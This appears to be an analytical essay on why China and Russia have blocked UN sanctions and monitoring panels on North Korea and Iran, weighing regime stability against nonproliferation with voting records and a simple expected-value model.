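# Regime stability versus nonproliferation in Chinese and Russian sanctions policy

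## North Korea, Iran and the vetoes of China and Russia

China and Russia both say they oppose nuclear weapons in North Korea and Iran. Both hold permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council, whose sanctions bind every UN member, and both voted for sanctions on the two countries between 2006 and 2017. Since 2022 they have blocked new sanctions on North Korea, and vetoes have ended the mandates of the independent experts assigned to report breaches. Scholars and diplomats offer several explanations. Beijing and Moscow may fear a friendly government's collapse or a wave of refugees, want a buffer against American forces, profit from trade, or want to keep American influence out. If a weaker state tried to build an AI system that other governments considered dangerous, the great power protecting it might block sanctions for the same reasons.

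Here, a *patron* is a great power that gives a weaker state trade, arms or diplomatic protection that the weaker state could not easily replace. The weaker state is its *client state*, which depends on the patron but does not necessarily obey it. *Nonproliferation* means preventing more states from acquiring nuclear weapons or, in the AI case, a dangerous AI capability. *Regime stability* means the survival of the ruling government, which differs from peace between states because a government can survive a war or fall in peacetime.

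### How the Council makes sanctions, and who enforces them

A Security Council sanctions resolution passes if at least nine of the fifteen members vote for it and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) vetoes it by voting against. An abstention by a permanent member does not block the resolution. Unless the original resolution sets an end date, lifting sanctions takes a new resolution, which any permanent member can also veto. Russia and China can therefore block new sanctions on North Korea, but they cannot repeal the existing ones if the United States, the United Kingdom or France vetoes the repeal.

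The Security Council has no customs officers or bank inspectors of its own, so it relies on governments to enforce sanctions. Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges all states to implement the Council's resolutions, as France's delegate reminded members in March 2026 (UN Transcripts, *Non-proliferation*, 2026). But if a ship carrying forbidden North Korean cargo docks in a Chinese port, Chinese officials decide whether it unloads. A government that ignores violations risks little except exposure, which is why so much of the later quarrel concerns the people who report them.

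Each set of sanctions has a committee of Council members that rules on requests for exemptions and keeps the list of sanctioned people and companies. The North Korean committee is called the 1718 Committee and the Iranian one the 1737 Committee, after the 2006 resolutions that created them. A *Panel of Experts*, made up of independent specialists, investigates. It reports violations to the Council and recommends further action, according to *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026). The 1737 Committee has no fixed term, but the panel's mandate expires unless the Council renews it, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* points out. A single permanent member can therefore end the monitoring by vetoing the renewal, without formally changing the sanctions.

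### The two programmes in late 2026

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 and is still expanding its production of bomb material. According to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026), Rafael Grossi, head of the UN's nuclear inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), announced in November 2026 that the country had built an extension to its original enrichment plant at the Yongbyon complex. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and uranium enriched to about 90 percent is suitable for a weapon. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reported that the work was under way by mid-September and the exterior was complete by late October. The agency has relied on satellite images and open sources since North Korea expelled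 its inspectors in 2009, and the images cannot show how many centrifuges are running inside the building.

Iran has no known nuclear weapon and denies seeking one. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, it held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, far above the 3.67 percent limit it had accepted in 2015. Inspectors have not been able to establish what happened to that uranium. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but have had no access to other facilities. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, whose condition is unknown. Iran declared that plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, but the bombing began the next day, when inspectors had planned to visit. The agency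 still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A second war with Israel and the United States, which began on 28 February 2026, has brought further strikes on nuclear sites.

Sanctions would have to persuade North Korea to give up nuclear weapons it already has, and Iran to stop short of building them.

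North Korea and Iran depend on China mainly for income. North Korea conducts nearly all of its recorded foreign trade with China, and China bought most of the oil that Iran exported in the years before the 2026 war. Russia's role is more military and diplomatic. The United States told the Security Council in March 2026 that Russia had bought Iranian drones since 2022, had acquired short-range ballistic missiles from Iran, and had recently supplied Iran with attack helicopters. South Korea and others have accused Russia of using North Korean munitions and missiles in Ukraine. These charges come from Russia's opponents, but if they are even roughly right, Russia also depends on Iran and North Korea for weapons.

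### From joint votes to vetoes

For more than a decade the permanent members acted together. China and Russia voted for every sanctions resolution on Iran from 2006 to 2010. The last and broadest, Resolution 1929, also established the Iran panel. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Tightening Sanctions Regime*, the official summary of the 2022 debate, reports that China's ambassador counted ten sanctions resolutions on North Korea. The Council unanimously adopted the last of these, Resolution 2397, in December 2017, promising to restrict North Korea further if the country launched another intercontinental missile.

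The main votes since then went as follows.

| Date | Draft before the Council | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May 2022 | New sanctions on North Korea | 13 | 2 (China, Russia) | 0 | Vetoed |
| 28 March 2024 | Another year for the North Korea panel | 13 | 1 (Russia) | 1 (China) | Vetoed; panel ends |
| 19 September 2025 | Continued sanctions relief for Iran | 4 (with China and Russia) | 9 | 2 | Fails; snapback proceeds |
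| 26 September 2025 | Six-month delay, proposed by China and Russia | 4 (with China and Russia) | 9 | 2 | Fails |
| 17 September 2026 | Another year for the Iran panel | 11 | 2 (China, Russia) | 2 (Pakistan, Somalia) | Vetoed; mandate ends |

*China, Russia veto new UN sanctions on North Korea* (DW, 2022) noted that the veto of May 2022 was the Security Council's first split over North Korea since it began punishing the country in 2006. The United States counted six North Korean intercontinental missile launches in the first five months of that year, and the Council's 2017 resolution had named such launches as grounds for further sanctions. China replied that more sanctions would not help and blamed Washington for failing to respond to the steps North Korea took in 2018. Russia called tighter sanctions inhumane. Both would have accepted a presidential statement, a formal text that imposes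 no measures, but they also wanted to reduce the existing pressure on North Korea and had their own draft to ease the sanctions.

In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The Council had renewed the panel unanimously for fourteen years, and the vote concerned only monitoring, not the sanctions themselves. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*, Russia argued that the panel had become a Western weapon, that it recycled headlines and poor photographs, and that the sanctions had no end date. Russia had asked for a one-year limit on the whole sanctions regime in return for renewing the panel. Any permanent member could then have ended the sanctions by vetoing their extension. The American delegate attributed the veto to the panel's reporting on Russia's own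 violations, which had begun the year before. South Korea's delegate called the veto "almost comparable to destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed."

The timing supports the American account. Russia voted to renew the panel year after year while the experts wrote mainly about others, and voted against renewal only after they began writing about Russia too. Its complaint that the sanctions were open-ended was accurate enough, but they had also been open-ended when Russia voted for the earlier renewals. China's conduct is harder to interpret. Beijing repeated that sanctions were not an end in themselves and then abstained, which did not affect the outcome.

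### Snapback, and whether it happened

The UN sanctions on Iran ended and later returned through an unusual procedure. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the Security Council's five permanent members and Germany to limit its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. The Council unanimously endorsed this agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in Resolution 2231. Security Council Report's briefing *Iran* (2025) describes the safeguard that the negotiators included, known as *snapback*. A party that believes another is guilty of "significant non-performance" first takes the complaint to the agreement's own dispute process, which has up to 35 days. If that fails, the party may notify the Council, which then has 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief. If it does not adopt one, the earlier sanctions return without a further vote.

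A permanent member can normally protect a friendly state by voting no, but snapback was drafted so that a no vote helps restore the sanctions. The United States, Britain or France could therefore restore them alone, and China and Russia, which had both agreed to this in 2015, could not use their votes to prevent it.

The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran then began to exceed the agreed limits. When the United States tried to use snapback in 2020, most of the Council replied that it could not, because it had left the agreement. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the "E3") had stayed in. On 28 August 2025 they notified the Council that Iran's enriched uranium had passed 8,400 kilograms, more than forty times the agreed limit. They had little time left, because the Council was due to close the Iranian file on 18 October and Russia would take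 over its rotating presidency that month. A draft resolution to continue sanctions relief failed on 19 September with only four votes in favour, so no veto was needed. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records Russia's objection before the vote that the E3 had no grounds to invoke snapback. A week later China and Russia proposed a six-month delay and lost by the same margin. Russia's delegate said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

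Western governments say that six earlier resolutions came back into force at the end of September 2025, restoring an arms embargo, asset freezes, a ban on enrichment and restrictions on ballistic missiles. They say the E3 followed the procedure exactly. The UN Secretariat agreed, telling member states that the resolutions had resumed and restoring the committee's website and sanctions list. Other governments have since sent the committee requests for exemptions, which suggests that they also accept that it exists.

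Russia and China hold that the old sanctions lost their force in 2015 and that any power to revive them ended when Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025. Russia made the fullest case for this position in the March 2026 debate. It argued that the E3 had themselves broken the agreement, by failing to deliver its economic benefits and by keeping sanctions they should have dropped in 2023, and that a party in breach cannot use a treaty's remedies. It also argued that the E3 had never exhausted the dispute process, so their notification was void and the vote of 19 September had no legal effect. Russia further claimed that the Secretariat had acted illegally.

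The disagreement turns on whether the notification of 28 August was valid. The expiry date gets most of the attention but cannot settle the matter, because if the sanctions returned in September, they did so three weeks before Resolution 2231 was due to end. Britain goes further, arguing in the July 2026 meeting recorded in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* that the completed snapback left Resolution 2231 itself in force. Russia's better argument is procedural, because the E3 opened the dispute process in January 2020 and then suspended it. Its claim that the E3 had forfeited their rights looks weaker, since they never left the agreement as the United States did.

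In practice, each government acts on its own interpretation. Governments that share Russia's view see no UN obligation to refuse Iranian arms or freeze Iranian assets. The most prominent of these are Russia and China, the two powers on which Iran most depends.

### A panel that never met

In the Western view, snapback also revived the Iran panel, but no expert ever served on the revived panel. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed members, but the Council had to approve them by consensus and did not reach one. In March 2026 the Iran sanctions committee still had no chair, and Russia and China had blocked its quarterly report. The American delegate said that by objecting to the report, the two countries had treated the committee as real.

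On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in twenty years (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). The mandate of the UN expert panel on Iran sanctions was due to expire on 26 September. The United States proposed extending it by a year, but China and Russia vetoed the draft resolution on 17 September. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said the Council had ended its consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue (China Daily, *China, Russia veto Iran sanctions panel extension at UN*, 2026). The American delegate replied that the experts would have exposed forbidden cooperation between Iran and its partners (Newsday, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026).

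Losing the Iran panel, which existed only on paper, mattered less in practice than losing the North Korea panel, which had been investigating for fourteen years when Russia shut it down in 2024. Washington now intends to press for a committee chair and an updated sanctions list instead, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Western governments could also copy the monitoring team set up after the North Korea panel ended, which includes France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Such a team can publish its findings, but it lacks the Council's authority and does not include China or Russia.

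Either China or Russia could have vetoed any of the sanctions resolutions passed between 2006 and 2017, and in 2015 either could have refused a mechanism that its own veto could not stop. Both governments helped to write the sanctions but later dismantled the means of finding out who was breaking them. Both still say they do not want North Korea or Iran to have nuclear weapons.

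## What it means to rank stability above nonproliferation

A common explanation for the vetoes is that China ranks stability above nonproliferation. The usual evidence is a Chinese slogan about North Korea, 不战、不乱、无核, or "no war, no instability, no nukes". In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Kleine-Ahlbrandt (2014) listed these as Beijing's priorities in descending order, but added that Chinese experts also read them as steps, each a precondition for the next. The second reading implies that Beijing intends to address North Korea's weapons eventually, whereas a government that merely ranks them last may never do so.

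Ranking stability above nonproliferation can mean at least four things. In an *absolute order*, even the smallest risk of collapse outweighs the largest gain from disarmament. Economists call these preferences lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order, in which a word's second letter matters only if the first letters match. A patron with these preferences would reject every measure that might weaken its client's government.

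In a *trade-off*, the patron dislikes both regime collapse and proliferation, and will accept some risk of collapse for a good enough chance of disarmament. Under a *limit*, it welcomes pressure up to a point and refuses anything beyond it. Chinese officials described sanctions in terms of a limit in 2013. According to Kleine-Ahlbrandt's *China's North Korea Policy*, published by 38 North, they insisted that enforcement be proportionate and moderate, and that it aim to restart talks, not to weaken the regime.

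In a *sequence*, the patron may want disarmament as much as anyone, but it tries to stabilise the situation first because it believes the client will disarm only once it feels safe.

China's voting record is strong evidence against an absolute order. Beijing voted for ten sanctions resolutions on North Korea, so unless Chinese officials thought none of them put the government in Pyongyang at any risk, they accepted some risk. The other three meanings are harder to tell apart from outside. A patron making a trade-off will appear to have a limit if harsher sanctions raise the risk of collapse faster than they raise the chance of disarmament. A patron can also sincerely intend a sequence or use it as an excuse to delay indefinitely.

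### Fear of war and fear of collapse

In 2013, 38 North ranked preventing armed conflict first among China's concerns on the Korean Peninsula, with preventing large-scale unrest or regime collapse a close second. The word "stability" covers both. The two concerns call for different policies, although they are connected, since a war could bring down Kim Jong Un's government and a collapse could draw in American and South Korean troops.

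If a patron feared only war, it would try to keep Washington and Pyongyang talking, object to American military exercises and criticise North Korea for provocations. It might even favour sanctions if the alternative were an American air strike. A patron that feared only the regime's collapse would resist harsh sanctions even when nobody was threatening force, and would keep food and fuel moving across the border.

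In its dealings with North Korea, China has acted on both a fear of war and a fear of regime collapse. It chaired the Six-Party Talks, in which the two Koreas, China, Japan, Russia and the United States negotiated over the North's nuclear programme until 2008. A senior Chinese foreign ministry official told Kleine-Ahlbrandt that the main aim was to "keep them talking and not fighting". Beijing also kept up the trade that sustains North Korea, partly because it worried that cutting economic ties could bring the regime down. Many of the Chinese analysts she interviewed worried more about another conventional attack on the South than about another nuclear test. They thought such an attack was more likely to start a war than it had been in 2010, when the North sank a South Korean warship and shelled a South Korean island. They also thought Washington could use an attack as an occasion to change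 the regime, which was part of why they feared a war.

### The pressure condition

An inequality shows why a patron's refusal to apply pressure is hard to interpret. Suppose other governments ask a patron to support sanctions on its client. Let *p* be the chance that the pressure disarms the client and *N* the patron's gain if it does. Let *q* be the chance that the pressure makes the client's government collapse and *C* the patron's loss if it does.

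If the pressure achieves neither, the patron is roughly where it started, so that outcome counts as zero. The expected value of applying pressure is then

pN − qC,

and pressure pays only if

**pN > qC.**

This is the *pressure condition*. Dividing both sides by qN gives p/q > C/N. So a patron that considers collapse five times as bad as disarmament is good will support pressure only if it thinks disarmament is more than five times as likely as collapse.

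The numbers below are invented, since nobody has measured these quantities for China or Russia.

| Patron's view | N | C | p | q | pN | qC | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse matters more; sanctions seem weak | 10 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Refuses |
| Collapse matters more; sanctions seem stronger | 10 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 1.5 | Agrees |
| Disarmament matters as much as collapse; sanctions seem nearly useless | 50 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Refuses |

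The patron's values are the same in the first and second rows. Its decision changes only because it thinks sanctions are more likely to work, and the threshold is p = 0.15. In the third row, the patron would gain as much from disarmament as it would lose from a collapse, but it still refuses to support sanctions because it thinks they are more likely to cause a collapse (3 percent) than to work (2 percent).

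The patrons in the first and third rows look identical to an outside observer, so a refusal does not show whether a patron cares less about the weapons or expects less from sanctions. The difference matters to anyone trying to change the patron's mind. The first patron might respond to evidence that the weapons threaten it too, or to assurances that would make a collapse less damaging. The third already wants the weapons gone but needs a reason to believe that sanctions would remove them.

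The same arithmetic can express the four meanings of ranking. An absolute order is the extreme case, in which C is so large that no N can match it. A limit appears when p and q change with the severity of the sanctions. With N still at 10 and C at 50, suppose mild sanctions have a 5 percent chance of disarming the client and a 0.5 percent chance of toppling it. The patron compares 0.5 with 0.25 and agrees. If severe sanctions double the chance of disarmament but multiply the risk of collapse by six, the patron compares 1 with 1.5, as in the first row, and refuses. In a sequence, the patron expects security guarantees to raise p, so it refuses today, when p is 0.10, and would agree later, when p is 0.20.

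The best evidence about Chinese estimates of p and q comes from interviews that Kleine-Ahlbrandt conducted in May and June 2013. According to 38 North, many Chinese analysts believed that no amount of pressure could make Pyongyang give up its weapons without large American concessions, which they did not expect. Their p was close to zero, so almost any risk of collapse would be reason enough for China to refuse. A much smaller group thought disarmament was attainable, but most of them believed that the necessary pressure would destabilise the peninsula or bring down the regime. Their q was high, and because they judged either result worse than a nuclear-armed North Korea, their C was above zero. Both views gave China reason to refuse, and we cannot tell from the interviews which one influenced the leadership more. The interviews are also old, and the people she quotes, some of them officials,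 are anonymous.

North Korea has tried to keep p low. On 21 September 2025, Kim told his parliament that the country would "never ever" give up its nuclear weapons (Davenport, *North Korea Rejects Talks With South Korea, Seeks Them With U.S.*, 2025). But p also depends on North Korea's patron, China, which accounted for 98 percent of the country's official trade in 2025 (ABC News, *What to know about North Korean leader Kim's summit*, 2026). Because sanctions can do little if Beijing does not enforce them, a Chinese official who predicts that they will fail is partly predicting China's own conduct.

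The pressure condition leaves out some other risks. Pressure could make war more likely if it cornered the client, or less likely if it gave Washington an alternative to bombing. A client could also respond by changing sides. Kleine-Ahlbrandt found Chinese diplomats worried that North Korea might make a deal with the United States, in which case Beijing would lose an ally even if the regime survived.

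A patron's response to measures that carry almost no risk of collapse is better evidence of its motives. Fear of collapse can explain a veto of a panel of experts only if the patron expects the panel's reports to lead to much tougher enforcement. The vetoes that ended the two panels are therefore harder to attribute to fear of collapse than the 2022 vetoes of new sanctions on North Korea.

### China's formulas, from 2013 to 2025

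In May 2013, three months after North Korea's third nuclear test, Kim sent Choe Ryong-hae, a senior officer, to Beijing as his envoy. Xi Jinping told Choe that China insisted on denuclearizing the peninsula, on keeping it peaceful and stable, and on solving problems through dialogue. Xi soon said much the same to the American and South Korean presidents. Because denuclearization came first in these "three insists", many Western officials and journalists concluded that Xi had made it China's top priority. Chinese analysts told Kleine-Ahlbrandt that the formula merely clarified a long-standing policy and did not place denuclearization above stability.

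The word order is weak evidence either way, since the older slogan puts nuclear weapons last and the newer one puts them first. China's conduct in 2013 supports the Chinese analysts' reading. Beijing voted for new UN sanctions after negotiating to weaken them, and its trade with North Korea continued largely unaffected by the nuclear test. But China kept voting for further sanctions until 2017, so if it had a limit on the sanctions it would accept, that limit was not fixed in 2013.

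Even in 2013, Beijing was careful about what it put in writing. 38 North describes a joint statement by Xi and the South Korean president, Park Geun-hye, that referred to "the development of nuclear weapons by related parties" without naming a country. Park's office had first announced that Xi opposed North Korea's possession of nuclear weapons, but later had to explain that this was an understanding between the two leaders and not part of the text.

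In November 2025, China dropped the word "denuclearization" from the discussion of Korea in its white paper, the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). The single paragraph on Korea doesn't mention North Korean weapons either. In it, China supports "peace, stability and prosperity" and a political solution, and calls on "relevant parties" to give up "aggressive deterrence and coercion". Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) called the white paper the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear weapons policy in some twenty years, so the omission is unlikely to be accidental. The white paper also supports nuclear-weapon-free zones from Latin America to Southeast Asia and the Middle East, but does not list the Korean Peninsula among them.

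The paragraph on Iran is more direct. China names the "Iranian nuclear issue", whereas for Korea it writes only of the "Korean Peninsula issue", and it takes some credit for the 2015 agreement. It then opposes "the use of force or illegal sanctions". In principle, "illegal" does not cover sanctions that the Security Council has lawfully adopted, but China denies that the UN sanctions restored in September 2025 have any legal force, so it can apply the word to those as well.

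China also condemns "favoring geopolitical interests over the international nuclear nonproliferation regime", and Western governments accuse China of nearly the same thing. China is objecting to the plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and to *extended deterrence*, a nuclear power's promise to defend an ally with its own nuclear weapons. The United States has made that promise to South Korea.

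### China's own case

Beijing's supporters would say that the missing word reflects a sequence. The fullest recent statement of this case is the Brookings Institution's spring 2026 commentary *China is confronting new realities on the Korean Peninsula*, which is not a government text but explains the reasoning more openly than official documents do.

The argument is that North Korea's weapons have become part of its government's legitimacy and long-term plans, so a demand for rapid disarmament cannot open a negotiation. Pressing that demand hardens Pyongyang's resistance and gives the United States, Japan and South Korea reasons to combine their forces more closely around China. Beijing fears regional instability more than a "frozen nuclear reality", so it prefers to stabilise first, through restored communication and a phased, monitored freeze, and to keep denuclearization as a long-term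 principle.

On this account, China has real objections to a nuclear-armed North Korea. If the world came to treat the North's arsenal as normal, South Korea and Japan would have a stronger case for building their own weapons, and the United States would strengthen its nuclear protection of both. China would face more nuclear-armed neighbours and a tighter American alliance system. In the pressure condition, N is therefore well above zero.

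China also defines the goal differently from Washington. When Chinese officials speak of denuclearizing the peninsula, they include the American nuclear guarantee to the South, the periodic deployment of American nuclear forces there, plans for South Korean nuclear submarines and any South Korean bomb. Beijing has a reasonable argument for this, since disarming North Korea alone would leave American nuclear protection next door to China and so benefit Beijing less than a settlement covering the whole peninsula. But the definition makes the goal depend on a concession that Washington and Seoul have little reason to offer while the North is armed, so China can endorse denuclearization with little prospect of having to act on it.

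Chinese analysts have long said that the United States should move first. They told Kleine-Ahlbrandt that whoever tied the knot must untie it, meaning that Washington should offer North Korea diplomatic recognition, a peace treaty and an end to sanctions. She replied that two decades of American security assurances had changed neither North Korea's policy nor China's habit of blaming Washington.

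Another difficulty with the sequence is its age. In 2013 Chinese analysts were already recommending a freeze first and disarmament later. The same advice was current in 2026, while North Korea was extending its enrichment plant at Yongbyon. If the first stage never ends, the sequence has the same effect as giving disarmament the lowest priority. China can fairly answer that years of sanctions have not disarmed North Korea either.

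### Russia's "closed issue"

Russia no longer promises North Korean disarmament, even as a distant second stage. On 26 September 2024, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov wrote on his ministry's website that the term "denuclearisation" had "lost all meaning" when applied to North Korea. "For us, this is a closed issue," he added (Popeski, 2024, *Russia's Lavrov says North Korea's nuclear status is a 'closed issue'*). Lavrov said Moscow understood why Pyongyang made nuclear weapons the foundation of its defence, and he promised to stand with North Korea against American nuclear planning with South Korea and Japan.

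Lavrov was objecting in part to closer American ties with Seoul. The two governments' Nuclear Consultative Group gives South Korea a say in how the United States would use nuclear weapons if the North attacked, but no part in delivering them. The Korea Daily's *Russia blames tighter South Korea-U.S. security ties for making North's denuclearization 'impossible'* reports that Lavrov cited such "new realities" and accused Washington of building a "nuclear alliance" in East Asia. But North Korea had been testing nuclear weapons since 2006, long before the group existed, so the group cannot explain why the North built its arsenal.

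If Lavrov meant what he wrote, Russia sees nothing to gain from disarming North Korea, so N is zero and no improvement in sanctions could persuade Moscow to support them. This differs from ranking stability above denuclearization, which would require Russia to still hold both goals. Lavrov's statement covered only North Korea, so it does not establish what Russia wants in Iran.

In September 2023 an interviewer asked Lavrov how Russia's continuing sanctions on North Korea fitted its new friendship with Pyongyang. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov's answer to a question* (2023), he replied that the Security Council had adopted them in a "totally different geopolitical situation", and that Russia had said firmly in 2017 that there would be no more. This is hard to reconcile with Russia's vote in December 2017 for Resolution 2397, which promised further restrictions.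 It is more likely that Russia changed its policy as its war in Ukraine brought it closer to North Korea, and that Lavrov then backdated the change to 2017.

South Korea has not accepted that denuclearization is a closed issue. After Lavrov spoke about the sanctions in the Russian parliament in February 2026, the South Korean foreign ministry replied that governments would keep discussing denuclearization, Asia Business Daily reported.

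### The Xi–Kim summits of 2026

Xi travelled to Pyongyang on 8 June 2026 for his first state visit there in seven years. Xinhua's *Xi, Kim hold talks in Pyongyang, pledge to advance China-DPRK ties* (2026), the official Chinese account, lists three commitments that Xi said would not change, among them "firm support" for Kim's leadership. He also proposed wider trade and more contact between the two countries' diplomats, police and armed forces. At lunch the next day he said he and Kim had discussed peace and stability "in the region and the world", according to Xinhua's *Xi's DPRK visit yields important consensus on bilateral ties* (2026). Neither side mentioned nuclear weapons in its public statements.

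Kim went to Beijing on 1 December for the first state visit to China by a North Korean leader in 44 years. Xi repeated the three commitments almost word for word. He called on the two ruling parties to learn from each other and strengthen their "long-term ruling capacity", according to Xinhua's *Xi holds talks with Kim* (2026). Over tea the next day, he described the relationship as one "between socialist countries", according to Xinhua's *Xi, Peng Liyuan have tea chat with Kim and his wife* (2026). North Korea's account emphasised the joint defence of sovereignty and security. The Korea Times' *Kim, Xi agree on jointly defending sovereignty, security in Beijing talks* (2026) noted that, again, neither country's state media mentioned the nuclear programme.

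These statements are about as close as a Chinese leader comes to endorsing regime stability by name. But a friendly communiqué is easy to issue, and Xi's support for Kim's rule does not show how much risk to that rule he would accept in exchange for disarmament. The dispute since the summits has been about the omission of the word "denuclearization."

Some analysts think China has tacitly accepted North Korea's nuclear weapons. Shortly after Xi met Kim in Beijing without any public mention of denuclearization, a former practitioner of Korea and China policy argued in the Brookings Institution commentary *Is China committed to North Korean denuclearization?* (autumn 2025) that Beijing appeared to be following Moscow, and called its silence "cynical and concerning".

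South Korea's government interprets China's silence differently. *China does not recognize North Korea as nuclear power* (Yi, 2026) quotes a senior official in the presidential office, who said after the December summit that China had never described North Korea as a nuclear weapons state and would gain nothing by doing so. The official also pointed out that the word had been missing in September 2025 and June 2026. Seoul still worries that Pyongyang could take the omission as tacit approval, and continues to raise the matter with Beijing.

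The joint declaration cited by the South Korean official is weaker evidence than he suggested. He said that China, Russia and the United States had affirmed their commitment to preventing proliferation, but the text, published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises only "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons" and does not mention North Korea. His other example is better. Beijing reported separately that Xi had called for adherence to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five nuclear-weapon states.

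A third group of analysts thinks the silence is a tactic. According to Teo and Ng (2026), in *China seeks influence over North Korea while sidestepping nuclear issue*, Beijing is avoiding the subject to gain influence over Kim and leverage over the United States, but has not given up hope of disarmament. AsiaOne's *North Korea says China summit concludes most significant year in bilateral ties* (2026) explains that China has reason to court Kim because North Korea's turn towards Russia has shaken its relationship with Beijing and Donald Trump is seeking his own talks with Kim.

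China has also left denuclearisation out of statements other than the accounts of the summits, where tact towards a guest could explain the omission. After Xi met Trump in May 2026, the White House announced that the two had "confirmed their shared goal to denuclearise North Korea". Chinese statements did not mention this goal, according to Fan (2026) in *Has Beijing given up on a nuclear weapon-free Korean peninsula?*. Beijing addressed its white paper to the world, and the passage on Korea does not mention denuclearisation either. China seems to have decided to stop raising the goal in public with any audience.

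That still falls short of Russia's position, since Lavrov declared the question closed and no Chinese leader has. Seoul is probably right that China does not recognise North Korea as a nuclear power, because recognition would damage a treaty that gives China a privileged status and would encourage its neighbours to arm. The sequence reading is less convincing. If Beijing were actively working through the first stage, one might expect the summit statements to contain some trace of the freeze or monitoring that supporters of this reading describe, but they contain none. Xi may have raised both in private.

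China's trade with North Korea may be better evidence than its choice of words. In the Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, said that the "real test" would be economic cooperation, because UN sanctions restrict so much of it. The sanctions bar industrial machinery and spare parts that North Korea wants for its factories. If China delivered such goods openly, that would suggest acceptance more strongly than a missing word, although China could also be acting for profit.

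## Why a patron that protects a regime limits what sanctions can do

China and Russia have both voted for sanctions that hurt their clients. A common argument holds that such sanctions could never disarm a client, however long they lasted:

1. The client's rulers see nuclear weapons as insurance for their own survival.
2. They will give the weapons up only if keeping them endangers their survival more than giving them up would.
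3. The patron blocks, or fails to enforce, any sanction severe enough to create that danger.
4. Therefore the sanctions a patron permits cannot disarm its client.

In 2016 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued that Beijing enforced sanctions on North Korea no more tightly than Pyongyang could bear, and that no economic pressure would persuade Kim Jong Un to give up nuclear weapons if he thought his survival depended on them. The Asan Forum's *Sanctions and Nuclear Weapons are Changing North Korea* similarly argued that sanctions would succeed only if Kim saw the nuclear programme as adding to his risks.

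Suppose, using invented numbers, that Kim thinks he has a 5 percent chance of losing power over the next decade if he keeps his weapons and a 25 percent chance if he surrenders them. Sanctions would have to raise the risk of keeping them above 25 percent before disarming became the safer choice. If China tolerates only enough pressure to raise it to 12 percent, Kim is worse off but keeps the weapons. This assumes that the risk of disarming stays at 25 percent and that Kim cares only about staying in power.

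### Weapons as insurance

North Korea's leaders talk as though their nuclear weapons protect them. In June 2016 an envoy told Chinese officials that the commitment to the nuclear programme was "permanent", according to the Cato Institute. The leaders have a reason to think so, because Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003 and rebels supported by NATO air strikes overthrew him in 2011. The weapons may also help Kim Jong Un at home, by bringing him prestige and keeping the army on his side. Vladimir Putin said in September 2017 that North Koreans would "rather eat grass" than abandon the programme if they did not feel safe, KPBS (2017) reported.

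Iran fits this pattern less well because it has no finished weapon. Only the ability to build one can protect its rulers, and they can trade away part of that ability while keeping the rest.

Even rulers in serious danger might not disarm. In *Why an Oil Embargo Won't Stop North Korea*, Zhao (2017) considered what would happen if China cut off the North's oil, as Washington was then demanding. A desperate government might back down, or it might threaten its neighbours more recklessly in the hope that they would give way first. Zhao thought the second response more likely. If that is right, sanctions could fail even without a patron's protection, and withdrawing it could lead to war instead of disarmament.

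### Iran's concessions of 2013 to 2015

Iran is the main counterexample, because its rulers made large concessions when they were in no evident danger of losing power. In November 2013 they agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5 percent and to dilute or convert their stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent, in return for limited sanctions relief. Under the 2015 agreement they removed about two-thirds of their installed centrifuges, kept no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and gave inspectors much wider access.

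From 2012, a European embargo and American sanctions roughly halved Iran's oil exports, and the rial lost more than half its value. But the security forces stayed loyal, and Iran held a presidential election on schedule in June 2013. Hassan Rouhani won it after promising to ease the sanctions through negotiation. *The Economic Costs of Trade Sanctions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that sanctions cost Iran 4.0 percent of its real income per person. The paper's own estimate for North Korea, after the sanctions of 2016 and 2017, is a 15.3 percent loss of real income. The two figures come from different models and can't be compared closely, but they make it hard to argue that Iran conceded because it was suffering more than North Korea.

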